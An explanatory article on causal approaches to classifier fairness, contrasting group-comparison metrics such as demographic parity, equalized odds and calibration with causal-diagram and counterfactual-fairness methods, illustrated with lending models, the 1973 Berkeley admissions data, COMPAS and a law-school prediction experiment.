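# Causal Diagrams in Classifier Fairness: Separating Direct Effects of Age, Sex and Race from Confounded Feature Effects

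## Protected attributes, features and causal diagrams

Causal analysis of classifier fairness uses cause-and-effect models to work out why an automated decision system treats groups of people differently. Suppose a lender's software refuses young applicants more often than old ones. The software may respond to age itself, or to something that tends to come with youth, such as a short credit history. Or the lender may happen to draw its young applicants from a region whose residents it refuses at every age, in which case the difference comes from the region and not from age or its effects. The refusal rates can be the same in all three cases, but the remedy differs, and the legal position may too. Causal diagrams, which show what influences what, help to distinguish the cases.

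### Inputs, outcomes and outputs

A classifier is a function that takes known facts about a case and returns a guess about an unknown fact. The textbook chapter *Classification* uses Y for the target, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, and Ŷ ("Y-hat") for the guess. Each input fact, such as income or length of credit history, is a feature (F). A protected attribute (A) is a characteristic, such as age, sex or race, on which law or policy restricts unequal treatment.

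A lender can include the protected attribute as a feature in the classifier or withhold it. Even if it is withheld, other features can still be correlated with it. When the chapter appeared, for example, having visited pinterest.com had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One such visit is very weak evidence of a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many similar clues, which together allow a fairly accurate guess.

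A past human decision, a recorded outcome and a model's output are easily confused. In lending, examples are a loan officer's refusal ten years ago, whether a borrower repaid, and the score that software gives the next applicant. A lender can train its software to predict repayment or to predict what its officers would have decided. In the second case, the officers' decisions, including their prejudices, become Y. Repayment data are also limited, because the lender has records only for people who got a loan. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) uses the example of COMPAS, in which courts in Broward County, Florida, use software to predict whether a person on parole will reoffend within two years. Here Y is reoffending and Ŷ is the risk label, and race may influence one of them through a causal path that does not lead to the other.

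*Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019), a paper on mobile-health diagnosis, represents training and prediction in one causal diagram. Training features and labels produce the model, which computes a predicted score from a new patient's features. The background variable in the diagram is not among the classifier's features, so it can affect the score only through the new patient's features or through the training data. In lending, age can affect the score in both ways, and each is open to a different objection.

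### Arrows, paths and missing arrows

In a causal diagram, each variable is a point, and an arrow from one to another marks a possible direct influence. Greenland and Pearl (2017), in *Causal Diagrams*, note that an arrow is direct only at the diagram's level of detail, since the diagram may omit intermediate steps. A path is any chain of arrows, whichever way they point. A directed path follows the arrows from tail to head, so it represents a causal route. The usual diagrams have no loops, so no variable can cause itself.

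The substantive assumptions in a causal diagram are in the arrows left out. Pearl (1995) made this point in *Causal diagrams for empirical research* with an example about soil fumigants and oats, and Plečko and Bareinboim apply it to fairness. Drawing an arrow from sex to an admission decision allows for an influence of any size, including zero, while leaving it out means assuming there is none.

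A mediator lies on a directed path between a cause and its effect. Older people have had more time to borrow and repay, so age influences the length of a credit history, which may in turn influence whether a lender refuses credit. Credit history is then a mediator on the path age → history → refusal.

A confounder creates an association between two variables by influencing both. Age, for example, turns hair grey. If it also lowers the chance of being refused a loan, grey-haired applicants will be refused less often, even though no lender looks at hair. This association comes from the back-door path hair ← age → refusal. A back-door path starts with an arrow pointing into the variable whose effect is in question, here hair. Comparing applicants of the same age closes the path and removes the association.

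A collider is a variable that two arrows on a path point into. Suppose sex and programming skill are unrelated among a firm's applicants, and the firm interviews every woman but only the men who program well (sex → interview ← skill). Among the people interviewed, the men will be better programmers on average, only because of how the firm chose whom to interview. In an extreme case from Greenland and Pearl, two independent variables each take the value 0 or 1, and a third variable is their sum. Among people whose sum is 1, the first two variables always have opposite values. Any data set limited to people who passed an earlier screen, such as the lender's repayment records, can show associations created by the selection.

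Controlling for every available variable is a bad idea. Holding a confounder fixed removes a false association, but holding a mediator fixed removes part of a real effect, and holding a collider fixed can create an association between otherwise unrelated variables.

### Seeing, setting and imagining

Researchers use the word "control" both for setting a variable's value, as in an experiment, and for comparing cases that happen to share a value. The notation do(X = x) means setting the value, which is called an intervention. Pearl, who then wrote it as set(X = x), defined it as removing the equation that determines X from a system of equations, substituting the constant x for X in the other equations, and leaving them otherwise unchanged. In the diagram, this removes every arrow into X. In the grey hair example, applicants observed to have grey hair are refused less often, but dyeing every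 applicant's hair grey would not change the number of refusals.

Analysts can rarely run such experiments on age or sex, so they want to know when ordinary records will do instead. Pearl's back-door criterion gives a sufficient condition. To find the effect of X on Y, look for a set of variables Z such that no member of Z lies downstream of X, and such that holding Z fixed blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow into X. If there is such a set, then

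P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y = y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z).

The adjustment formula takes the rate of y within each level of Z and averages those rates, weighting each by that level's share of the whole population.

A counterfactual concerns a single person, for example what would have happened to an applicant had her sex been different, given everything else that was true of her. Plečko and Bareinboim make this easy to compute in a toy model of the 1973 admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. Each applicant has two hidden numbers, drawn at random between 0 and 1. A woman applies to a science department if her first number is below 0.5, and a man if his is below 0.7; the difference represents social pressure. Science departments admit anyone whose second number is below 0.8, and arts departments anyone whose second number is below 0.1. The admission rule has no term for sex,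 but the admission rate for men is still 14 percentage points higher (0.2 × 0.7), which matches the gap in the real Berkeley data.

Now take a woman whose numbers are 0.6 and 0.5. She applies to an arts department and fails to get in. As a man with the same two numbers she would have applied to science and succeeded. Changing only the entry for sex on her form would have done nothing for her, because the admission rule ignores it. Flipping an attribute in a model's input is therefore a different exercise from asking how the person would have fared with a different attribute, and the two can give opposite answers. Nobody can observe both versions of the applicant, so the counterfactual answer rests on the equations. (Whether it makes sense to speak of setting someone's sex or race at all is a separate dispute.)

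### Two credit models with the same age gap

Half of a lender's applicants are young and half are old. Eighty percent of the young applicants and 20% of the old ones have a short credit history. Model 1 uses age but not credit history, and rejects 40% of the young and 10% of the old. Model 2 uses credit history but not age, and rejects 60% of applicants with a short history and 10% of the rest.

| Share refused | Model 1 | Model 2 |
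|---|---|---|
| Young, short history | 40% | 60% |
| Young, long history | 40% | 10% |
| Old, short history | 10% | 60% |
| Old, long history | 10% | 10% |
| All young | 40% | 50% |
| All old | 10% | 20% |
| All with short history | 34% | 60% |
| All with long history | 16% | 10% |

Both models have a 30-point age gap. In Model 1 the gap is a direct effect of age, while in Model 2 it comes entirely through credit history, so two applicants with the same history have the same chance whatever their ages.

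Model 1's refusal rates by credit history are misleading, because the model does not use credit history. Half of all applicants have a short history, and 80% of those are young, so their refusal rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. Among applicants with a long history, 20% are young, and the refusal rate is 16%. An auditor who had only those two rates would wrongly attribute the 18-point difference to credit history instead of age.

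Holding age fixed removes the difference between short and long histories in Model 1, which refuses 40% of young applicants and 10% of old ones whatever their histories. By the adjustment formula, Model 1 would refuse 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25% of applicants whether they all had short histories or all had long ones. In Model 2, the 50-point difference between short and long histories remains at both ages because history itself affects the decision.

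### Three questions about one model

An auditor with access to the software can test whether a model uses an applicant's age by changing the age and keeping every other input the same. In Model 1, this moves the chance of refusal between 40% and 10%, while in Model 2 it has no effect. The test works because the output depends only on the inputs and perhaps a random draw. A human committee is harder to audit this way because its members may have noticed things that aren't in any file.

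Often, though, the auditor has only the inputs and the results. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) addresses this situation for rankings, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Its method, CONDOR, removes whatever the observed features can predict from both the ranking and the protected attribute, then measures the remaining association. A test that conditions on credit history would flag only Model 1, while a test that ignores features would flag both credit models. The result depends on having the right list of features. If a model uses an input that the auditor lacks, and that input varies with age, an association will remain even though the model never reads age.

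**Does the model use the feature, or do the feature and output only move together because of the attribute?** Changing credit history while holding age fixed changes the output of Model 2 but not Model 1. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) describes a method for addressing this general kind of question in image classifiers. It looks for causal structure in many resampled copies of the data and counts how often each human-readable characteristic comes out as a cause, or possible cause, of the predicted label. For a pneumonia X-ray classifier, the stable possible causes included effusion (fluid around the lung) and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). For a bird classifier, they were mainly wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape. The effect under study in both experiments is Ŷ, the predicted label, so finding that effusion influences it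 is a finding about the software, and would hold even if the software were bad at diagnosing pneumonia.

The table of refusal rates cannot show whether the model learned to weigh the feature because it matters or because it stands in for the attribute, since that depends on how the model came about. A rule like Model 2's might exist because borrowers with short histories default more often at every age. Or the training labels might have been past decisions like Model 1's, which depended on age alone, and a learning algorithm without access to age learned the 18-point difference by credit history instead.

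Training data with age added back can show whether credit history helps predict the label beyond what age predicts. If labels still differ by credit history among people of the same age, it does; otherwise, credit history was a stand-in for age. Even a difference at fixed age might come from something else, such as income, so this comparison does not show whether credit history affects the label.

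People who complain that a model "uses credit history as a proxy for age" usually have this last question in mind, but they often give evidence about one of the other two.

### Two roles for age, and two senses of "confounded"

A variable's role in the same causal diagram depends on which effect is being estimated. When estimating the effect of credit history on refusal, age is a confounder. It influences credit history and may influence refusal, so it has to be held fixed. When estimating the effect of age, credit history is a mediator, and holding it fixed removes whatever part of the effect passes through it.

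This makes it risky to read several effects off a single regression, a formula fitted to predict refusals from several variables. If we fit Model 2's refusals to age and credit history together, the coefficients are 0 for age and 50 points for a short history. Both are correct, but the 50 is the whole effect of history, while the 0 is only the part of age's effect that bypasses history. The whole effect of age is 30 points. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) warns against treating such coefficients as comparable. Its title refers to the table where medical papers tend to list coefficients.

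*Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* (Green and Popham, 2019) works through an example using survey data on 1,248 people aged 35 in the west of Scotland. It assumes that education influences occupation, that both influence income, and that all three influence health. Education therefore has the same place in the diagram as age does in lending. With all three in one regression, low education multiplies the odds of poor health by 1.44, a manual occupation by 1.99 and a low income by 1.68, so education appears least important. Comparing total effects requires adjusting for each variable's causes but not its consequences. The figures are then 2.43 for education, 2.33 for occupation and 1.68 for income. The margins of error are wide and overlap, so these results don't support conclusions about health, but they show that a change in adjustment alone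 can move education from the smallest estimate to the largest.

The word "confounded" has two senses in this literature. Plečko and Bareinboim use it to mean that a third variable is a common source of the attribute and the output. In the COMPAS data, non-White defendants are nine percentage points more likely than White ones to get the high-risk label, and the diagram treats age and sex as confounders. If the groups differ in average age for reasons that race does not cause, and the label depends on age, then part of that gap reflects age and is a spurious effect. Their standard fairness model is a template with four slots: the attribute, confounders that the attribute does not influence, mediators that it may influence, and the outcome. The template allows unrecorded common causes between the attribute and the confounders, but not between any other two slots. *Automatic Causal Fairness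 Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) builds on the same template.

In the other sense, the attribute is itself the common cause, and it confounds the link between a feature and the output. This is a confounded feature association. Examples are the link between grey hair and refusals and, in Model 1, the link between credit history and refusals. An auditor corrects for it by holding the attribute fixed, but corrects for a spurious effect by holding the outside variable fixed, so correcting for one does not correct for the other.

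Confounding can hide a real effect as well as create a false one. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, imagine a system that decides which teachers to fire, and ask whether it penalises teachers whose classes began the year with low scores. It fires 5.8% of them and 5.8% of the teachers whose classes began with high scores, so comparing the overall rates shows no penalty. But the school's location influences both the pupils' starting level and the firing decision. In rich neighbourhoods, the system fires 25% of teachers with low-scoring classes and under 7% of those with high-scoring ones. Only one in five classes there starts with low scores, so the 25% has little effect on the overall rate. Adjusting for location gives a firing rate of 13% for teachers with low-scoring classes and about 4.4% for the others.

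## The view that group comparisons are enough

Much of the research on classifier fairness uses no causal diagram. An auditor divides people by the protected attribute and compares how often each group gets a favourable output. People who think this is enough accept that gaps have causes, but they argue that a fairness standard should rest on the gap itself, which anyone can measure, because claims about its causes depend on assumptions that the data cannot test.

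### Four measures

Demographic parity requires equal rates of the favourable output. With Ŷ = 1 for approval and two groups, A = 0 and A = 1, the condition is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats two older objections to demographic parity. A lender can satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates match. If the groups repay at different rates, it also rules out even a classifier that predicts every repayment correctly.

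Conditional parity makes the same comparison within strata, meaning sets of people who share a value of some factor S that the auditor accepts as a legitimate ground for the decision:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, S = s) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, S = s) for every s.

Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, proposed an early version of conditional parity because a factor such as education may explain part of a gap. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) gives the example of comparing black and white defendants with the same number of prior convictions. Conditional parity and demographic parity can easily conflict. *Fairness in AI* (2024) imagines 20 men and 10 women applying for a job, of whom 10 men and 6 women are young. If the firm hires all the young applicants and nobody else, it hires 50% of the men and 60% of the women, which violates demographic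 parity. But it treats the sexes identically within each age band, so it satisfies conditional parity with age as the stratum.

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, compares people with the same recorded outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1.

In lending, this means approving the same share of eventual repayers in each group, and the same share of eventual defaulters. A perfect predictor always passes. But the condition doesn't test whether Y itself is biased. If Y records loan officers' past decisions, software that reproduces all of them also passes, however prejudiced the officers were.

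Calibration applies to a score R, such as an estimated probability of repayment. Among people with the same score, each group should have the same frequency of the outcome, and the score should equal that frequency:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 1) = r.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that calibration generally conflicts with a version of equalized odds that requires people with the same outcome to have the same average score in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its share of positive outcomes, p. If s₁ and s₀ are the average scores of members with positive and negative outcomes, it follows that p(1 − s₁) = (1 − p)s₀. When two groups differ in p but share the same s₁ and s₀, the equation holds for both only if s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0, which means the score is never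 wrong.

The dispute over COMPAS, the Florida risk software, was of this kind. Critics showed that the software more often overstated the risk of black defendants and more often understated that of white defendants. Defenders answered that the scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both statements can be true, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that human judges who assign risk scores face the same conflict.

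### The case for counting

Hardt and colleagues call a test "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of the recorded outcome, the protected attribute and the output or score. When all three are yes-or-no variables, that distribution consists of eight proportions, which an auditor can estimate accurately from a sample of reasonable size. The auditor doesn't have to decide what causes what, and two auditors with the same records will get the same answer. Conditional parity also requires one or more features, but an auditor can still check it by counting records.

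Outsiders can also run these tests on secret software. Hardt and colleagues did so with 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 and data on race and later defaults. Without knowing the formula behind the scores, they showed that under a single cutoff for everyone, black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify for a loan than their white or Asian counterparts. Flipping an attribute in the input would have required access to the software.

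Group comparisons also resemble the way authorities look for discrimination. Hardt and colleagues note that the legal literature has an "80% rule", which treats a process as suspect when one group's success rate is no more than 80% of another's. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024), a study of UK law, identifies demographic parity and conditional parity as its two core metrics. For EU law, *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) proposes "conditional demographic disparity", which compares a disadvantaged group's share of the rejections with its share of the acceptances. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) gives a formula for this comparison within strata. For a yes-or-no decision, the two shares are equal exactly when conditional parity holds, since both mean that group and decision are unrelated within the stratum.

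The EU proposal reports the size of a disparity and leaves a court to decide whether it is illegal. This is the most defensible form of the statistical position. On this view, a disparity is a reason to investigate, and requiring a full causal model before anyone may raise a concern would protect whoever holds the data.

### Berkeley, 1973

Berkeley's graduate admissions are the standard test case. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) examined 12,763 applications for autumn 1973. The university admitted 3,738 of 8,442 men (44.3%) and 1,494 of 4,321 women (34.6%), a gap of 9.7 percentage points. If sex and admission had been unrelated, about 277 more women would have got in. The women's rate was 78% of the men's, so Berkeley would have failed the 80% rule. Bickel and colleagues thought federal agencies would have felt justified in withholding research money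 because of these totals.

Departments made most of the decisions, so the researchers looked for the departments responsible. Of the 85 they could test, only four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26 women, while six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64 men.

The explanation was that women tended to apply to departments that rejected more people of both sexes. They made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English but only 2% of those to mechanical engineering. Bickel and colleagues compared this to fish of the same size swimming toward a net with two sizes of mesh. If all the females try the small mesh and all the males try the large one, only males get through. When the researchers calculated the expected number of women admitted to each department and added up the results, they found that the university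 had admitted 60 more women than expected. A difference that large in either direction would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Later writers often give the Berkeley gap as 14 percentage points instead of 9.7. The larger figure comes from a teaching data set that covers only the six largest departments. *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*, the data set's documentation in the statistical software R, gives admission rates of 44.5% for men and 30.4% for women among 4,526 applicants. Plečko and Bareinboim's 14-point figure matches this subset, not the whole campus.

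| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 44.5% | 30.4% |

The gap is wider here because the link between how hard a department was to get into and its share of women applicants was stronger among large departments. In the table, 51% of the men and 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which were by far the easiest to get into.

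Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, a textbook extract with the same title as the original article, average the six departments' admission rates using the same weights for both sexes and get 39% for men and 43% for women. Almost all of the four-point difference comes from department A, to which only 108 women applied. The difference is therefore weak evidence of a general preference for women, but much stronger evidence that the 14-point gap did not come from departments turning women away.

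### Two admission rules with one gap

Plečko and Bareinboim use the Berkeley figure to show that a gap between groups reveals little about its source. In their story, rejected applicants sue a university over the 14 points. The university actually follows the rule in the toy model described earlier, where sex shifts department choice by 20 points and department shifts admission by 70. The plaintiffs' analysts propose a different rule, in which men still apply to science more often, but department has no effect on admission and being male directly adds 14 points.

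| Share admitted | University's rule | Plaintiffs' version |
|---|---|---|
| Women, arts | 10% | 10% |
| Men, arts | 10% | 24% |
| Women, science | 80% | 10% |
| Men, science | 80% | 24% |
| All women | 45% | 10% |
| All men | 59% | 24% |

In models of this form, the gap equals α + λβ, where α is the direct effect of sex on admission, λ is the effect of sex on department choice, and β is the effect of department on admission. The university's rule gives 0 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and the plaintiffs' version gives 0.14 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.14.

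The overall admission rates differ between the two versions only because of the numbers chosen here. An analyst who saw these rates, and not just the gap, might be able to tell the versions apart. But if the plaintiffs' version started from a base rate of 45% instead of 10%, it would also admit 45% of women and 59% of men, and no table of admissions by sex could distinguish it from the university's rule.

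Plečko and Bareinboim generalise the example in a lemma. They call a measure admissible for a mechanism if it must be zero whenever the mechanism is absent, so a non-zero value proves that the mechanism exists. The lemma states that the group gap is not admissible for the direct, indirect or spurious mechanism, because the gap can be non-zero when any one of them is absent. The gap is 14 points under both the university's rule, which has no direct mechanism, and the plaintiffs' version, which has no indirect mechanism. Neither has a common cause of sex and admission, so both are also counterexamples for the spurious mechanism.

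If all three mechanisms were absent, there would be no gap. A gap too large to be due to chance therefore still shows that at least one is present, provided that the way the records were selected did not create the gap.

The absence of a gap proves less, because direct and indirect effects can cancel out. Suppose a university starts from a base admission rate of 20%, adds 70 percentage points for science applicants and subtracts 14 for men. It admits 20% of women and 6% of men in arts, and 90% and 76% in science. Because a larger share of men apply to science, both sexes have an overall admission rate of 55%. The direct effect of −14 points offsets the indirect effect of +14 from men's choice of subject, so the university satisfies demographic parity while penalising every man who applies.

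### What the department column settles

Defenders of group comparisons can fairly reply that the lemma concerns only the raw gap, which is the measure behind demographic parity, and that other comparisons are available. Once the records include department, conditional parity distinguishes the two rules. Men and women have equal rates in each department under the university's rule, while men are 14 points ahead in each under the plaintiffs' version. Conditional parity also detects the university that penalises men. Bickel and colleagues made this comparison in 1975 without a causal diagram. The example therefore shows that demographic parity fails as a test for direct discrimination, but it doesn't refute the statistical approach as a whole.

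But adding columns to the data does not always help. Hardt and colleagues, who favour a group measure, constructed two hypothetical cases to show its limits. In the first, repayment is related to group membership, and an applicant's financial record depends only on whether they are the kind of person who repays. The most accurate score combines the financial record with a bonus or penalty for the applicant's group, which looks like profiling. In the second, the groups differ in wealth, and wealth alone determines the chance of repayment, so the most accurate score is wealth.

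Outcome, group and score have the same joint distribution in both worlds, so every oblivious test must produce the same result for both scores. Both fail equalized odds, and meeting it requires subtracting the group term from each. This removes the profiling in the first world, but in the second it lowers the scores of people in the wealthier group relative to equally wealthy people in the other group.

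Even a complete table of the features is consistent with both readings, because the wealth figure in the second world is exactly the sum of the two features in the first. To choose between the readings, an analyst would have to know what the columns mean and which came first. At Berkeley everybody knew that applicants chose a department before it decided whether to admit them, which is why adding the department column was so useful. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) argues more generally that criteria based only on the joint distribution of output, attribute, features and outcome cannot settle questions of fairness conclusively. This also applies to conditional parity.

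### Choosing what to hold fixed

The meaning of conditional parity depends on its strata. With no strata, it is the same as demographic parity. If the strata fix every input the model uses, any model that does not use the protected attribute passes automatically. The lending model based on credit history passes this way when the strata are short and long histories. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) describes it as a weakness that the paper's version of conditional parity can hold only if the algorithm ignores the attribute.

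A decision maker who can choose the strata can therefore influence the verdict. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that people can game the test this way and recommends that domain experts or legal officers choose the strata. Testing every possible combination of strata doesn't solve the problem, because the search tends to produce false positives, as *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* notes. Bickel and colleagues ran into this with only one stratifying variable. If they had picked the department with the strongest bias against women in advance, the probability of a result that extreme arising by chance would have been 69 in 100,000. Across 85 departments, the probability of at least one such result was about 57 in 1,000.

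Fine strata can also lack members of one group, which makes comparison impossible. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) limits its definition to strata that contain members of both groups. At Berkeley, the main analysis excluded 16 of the 101 departments because they had no women applicants or had rejected nobody.

It is harder to decide which factors are legitimate. Suppose the department column in the university's table above instead recorded a rating of "promising" or "not promising". An admissions officer who knows each applicant's sex gives the better rating to 70% of men and 50% of women, and the university then admits 80% of the promising applicants and 10% of the rest. Every number is the same as before, and men and women with the same rating have the same chance of admission. Yet few people would accept the rating as a defence, because the university's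 own officer produced the gap. The causal diagram also has the same shape in both cases, with sex influencing a mediator that influences admission, so someone still has to judge whether that route is acceptable.

That judgement is contestable even for departments. Bickel and colleagues cleared the admissions committees but argued that upbringing and schooling had steered women towards crowded, poorly funded fields, partly by leaving them with less mathematics. Comparing men and women within departments treats these influences as fixed before the university became involved.

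Comparing groups within a legitimate stratum can still mislead if the people in it are not comparable. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (2021) describes a lending case in which equal approval rates at the same credit history would disadvantage women. This could happen if women repaid more reliably than men with the same history. Stratifying on a mediator can also create a false gap when a hidden cause influences both the mediator and the output.

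Bickel and colleagues stated that their analysis assumed men and women were equally qualified in each field. This assumption could in theory have been checked against test scores and grades, but the researchers saw enormous practical difficulties in doing so. The claim that group measures need no untestable assumptions therefore holds only for calculating them, not for interpreting them. For example, Department A admitted 82% of its female applicants and 62% of its male applicants. These rates cannot show whether the department favoured women or whether the 108 women who applied there were stronger candidates than the men.

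## The view that the attribute should have no causal effect at all

Another approach compares each person with herself instead of comparing groups. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness* that a prediction about someone is fair if it would have been the same had her race, sex or age been different. Everything the attribute influences changes along with it, so if youth shortens credit histories, a young applicant is compared with the older person she might have been, who would probably have a longer history. Both of the credit models described earlier fail this test, because it rules out any effect of age on the refusal, whether direct or through credit history.

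### The definition and how to compute it

Let X stand for a person's features other than the protected attribute, and U for background variables, meaning unrecorded factors such as talent or luck that nothing else in the model influences. A set of equations, called structural equations, determines X from A and U. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for all features x, outputs y, and attribute values a and a′,

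P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

Both sides describe the same person, who has features x and attribute a. The subscript A←a′ means that we set her attribute to a′ and recompute every variable downstream of it.

We can illustrate the calculation's three steps with the toy model of Berkeley. Suppose we know only that a woman applied to an arts department.

1. **Infer the background variables (abduction).** Women apply to science if their first hidden number is below 0.5, so hers must be between 0.5 and 1. Her choice of department says nothing about her second number.
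2. **Change the attribute (action).** As a man, she would have applied to science with any first number below 0.7.
3. **Recompute (prediction).** There is a 40% chance that her number is below 0.7. In that case she would have applied to science and had an 80% chance of admission. Otherwise she would still have applied to arts, with a 10% chance. Her overall chance as a man is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 10% = 38%.

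As a woman, her chance is 10%, so the university's rule is not counterfactually fair, even though it treats men and women identically within each department. Women who applied to science would have done the same had they been men, so they lose nothing. The whole 14-point gap comes from the half of women who applied to arts, who lose 28 points on average.

Kusner and colleagues did not think such a result should always count against a university. In an appendix, they call the Berkeley gap acceptable if the applicants really chose their departments themselves, and they sketch a variant of their criterion that exempts selected causal pathways.

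They did insist on testing individuals rather than averages. A rule that strongly favours half the population and strongly penalises the other half could have no average effect.

### Why a fair predictor may need the attribute

Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. If X measures the preference for red cars and U measures aggression, a simple version of the example is

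X = αA + βU and Y = γU.

An insurer that uses only the car will overcharge members of that race. If it fits a regression to both car and race, it gets

Ŷ = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = γU.

The second term subtracts race's effect on the choice of car, leaving only aggression. The predictor that uses race therefore meets the criterion, and the one that ignores race fails it. An auditor who changed the race entry but not the car would reach the opposite verdict on both, because that test detects only direct effects.

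The easiest way to satisfy the criterion is to use only variables that the attribute does not influence. Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to find them, which need increasingly strong assumptions. At Level 1, the developer uses only recorded features that are not downstream of the attribute. This requires knowing the causal order roughly, but there may be few such features or none. At Level 2, the developer assumes that an unrecorded variable, such as knowledge, influences the features with some randomness, and estimates that variable from the features. At Level 3, the developer assumes equations with no randomness beyond the background variables. For example, if a feature equals a fixed function of the attribute plus an error term, the developer can calculate the error term exactly and use it as an input.

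The FairLearning algorithm takes the causal model as given. For each person in the training data, it draws many plausible values of the background variables, given that person's attribute and features. It then trains a predictor of Y on those values and on any recorded features that the attribute does not influence. For a new person, it draws values in the same way and averages the predictions.

### The law-school experiment

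Kusner and colleagues tried this on survey data about 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They aimed to predict a student's first-year average from earlier college grades and the law-school entrance test. They believed that race and sex influenced both predictors, so they had no usable features at Level 1.

For Level 2, they assumed that knowledge, race and sex influence college grades, the test score and the first-year average, and that knowledge is independent of race and sex. For Level 3, they predicted grades and test scores from race and sex and kept the residuals. They trained each predictor on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest.

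| Predictor | Inputs | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Grades, test score, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Grades, test score | 0.894 |
| Level 2 | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Level 3 | Leftover parts of grades and test score | 0.918 |

The fair predictors' errors were about 5% and 6% higher than the full model's. But these errors are measured against the recorded first-year average, which the researchers also believed to be biased, so the full model may be more accurate partly because it reproduces that bias.

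To check the two ordinary predictors, Kusner and colleagues assumed that the Level 2 model was true and used it to simulate students with their race or sex changed. Changing race shifted the predictions of both. Changing sex had little effect, because sex had almost no influence on grades or test scores in the fitted model. The experiment shows how the method works if its causal model is right, but it doesn't test that assumption. They defend this as normal practice for evaluating causal methods.

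### Effects that cancel

Plečko and Bareinboim object that a total effect of zero can hide discrimination. They imagine a start-up where A is 1 for men and 0 for women, W is job performance and Y is salary, both measured relative to some baseline:

W = −A + U₁

Y = A + W + U₂

Being a man lowers performance by 1, but the executive who sets salaries pays men 1 more than women for the same performance. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = U₁ + U₂, so changing someone's sex never changes their salary. A woman with U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 0 has a performance of 1 and a salary of 1. If she had been a man, her performance would have been 0 and her salary would still have been 1. But a man with her actual performance and the same U₂ would earn 2.

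Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, answers that this example contains no predictor. Silva, one of the four researchers who proposed the criterion, says it is meant for deciding what information a new predictor may use, not for judging existing salaries.

This distinction is correct, but it doesn't solve the problem. Silva shows that the best counterfactually fair predictor of salary here is Ŷ = U₁. Since U₁ = W + A, software that used it would also score a man 1 higher than a woman with the same performance. Silva replies that developers who dislike this result are responsible for it, because they chose to remove the influence of sex on performance. If they consider that influence legitimate, they should exempt it and use W.

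The disagreement is therefore about which influences need correcting. Another of Silva's examples shows why someone might want this kind of correction. Two law-school applicants have the same grades, but one has a disability that limits how long she can study. Her grades would have been at least as high without the disability, and the other applicant's would have been no higher with it. If a predictor's score rises with both the grades a person would get with the disability and the grades they would get without it, it will never rank the disabled applicant lower.

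Most people would welcome that adjustment, but the same procedure erases the women's better performance in the salary example. The basic criterion removes every influence of the attribute, whether it is a disadvantage to overcome or an advantage that someone might deserve to keep.

### Two equations that fit the same data

A second objection is that data cannot settle what would have happened to an individual. Plečko and Bareinboim replace the first salary equation with

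W = −A + (−1)^A U₁,

where U₁ follows a bell curve centred on zero. Nothing changes for women. For men, performance becomes −1 − U₁ instead of −1 + U₁. Because U₁ is symmetric about zero, the distribution of men's performance stays the same. The causal diagram is also unchanged.

But the counterfactuals are very different. The woman who performs at 1 would now have performed at −2 as a man, and her salary would have been −1 instead of 1. A woman who performs at −1 would have gained by being a man. Even an experiment that could assign sex at random would not distinguish the two equations, because these gains and losses average to zero and each person would be observed as only one sex.

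Plečko and Bareinboim prove that if the attribute influences the outcome through any mediator, data and a complete causal diagram are not enough to compute the quantities behind counterfactual fairness, even when there are no hidden common causes. Further assumptions can sometimes help, such as that the attribute never raises some people's performance while lowering others'.

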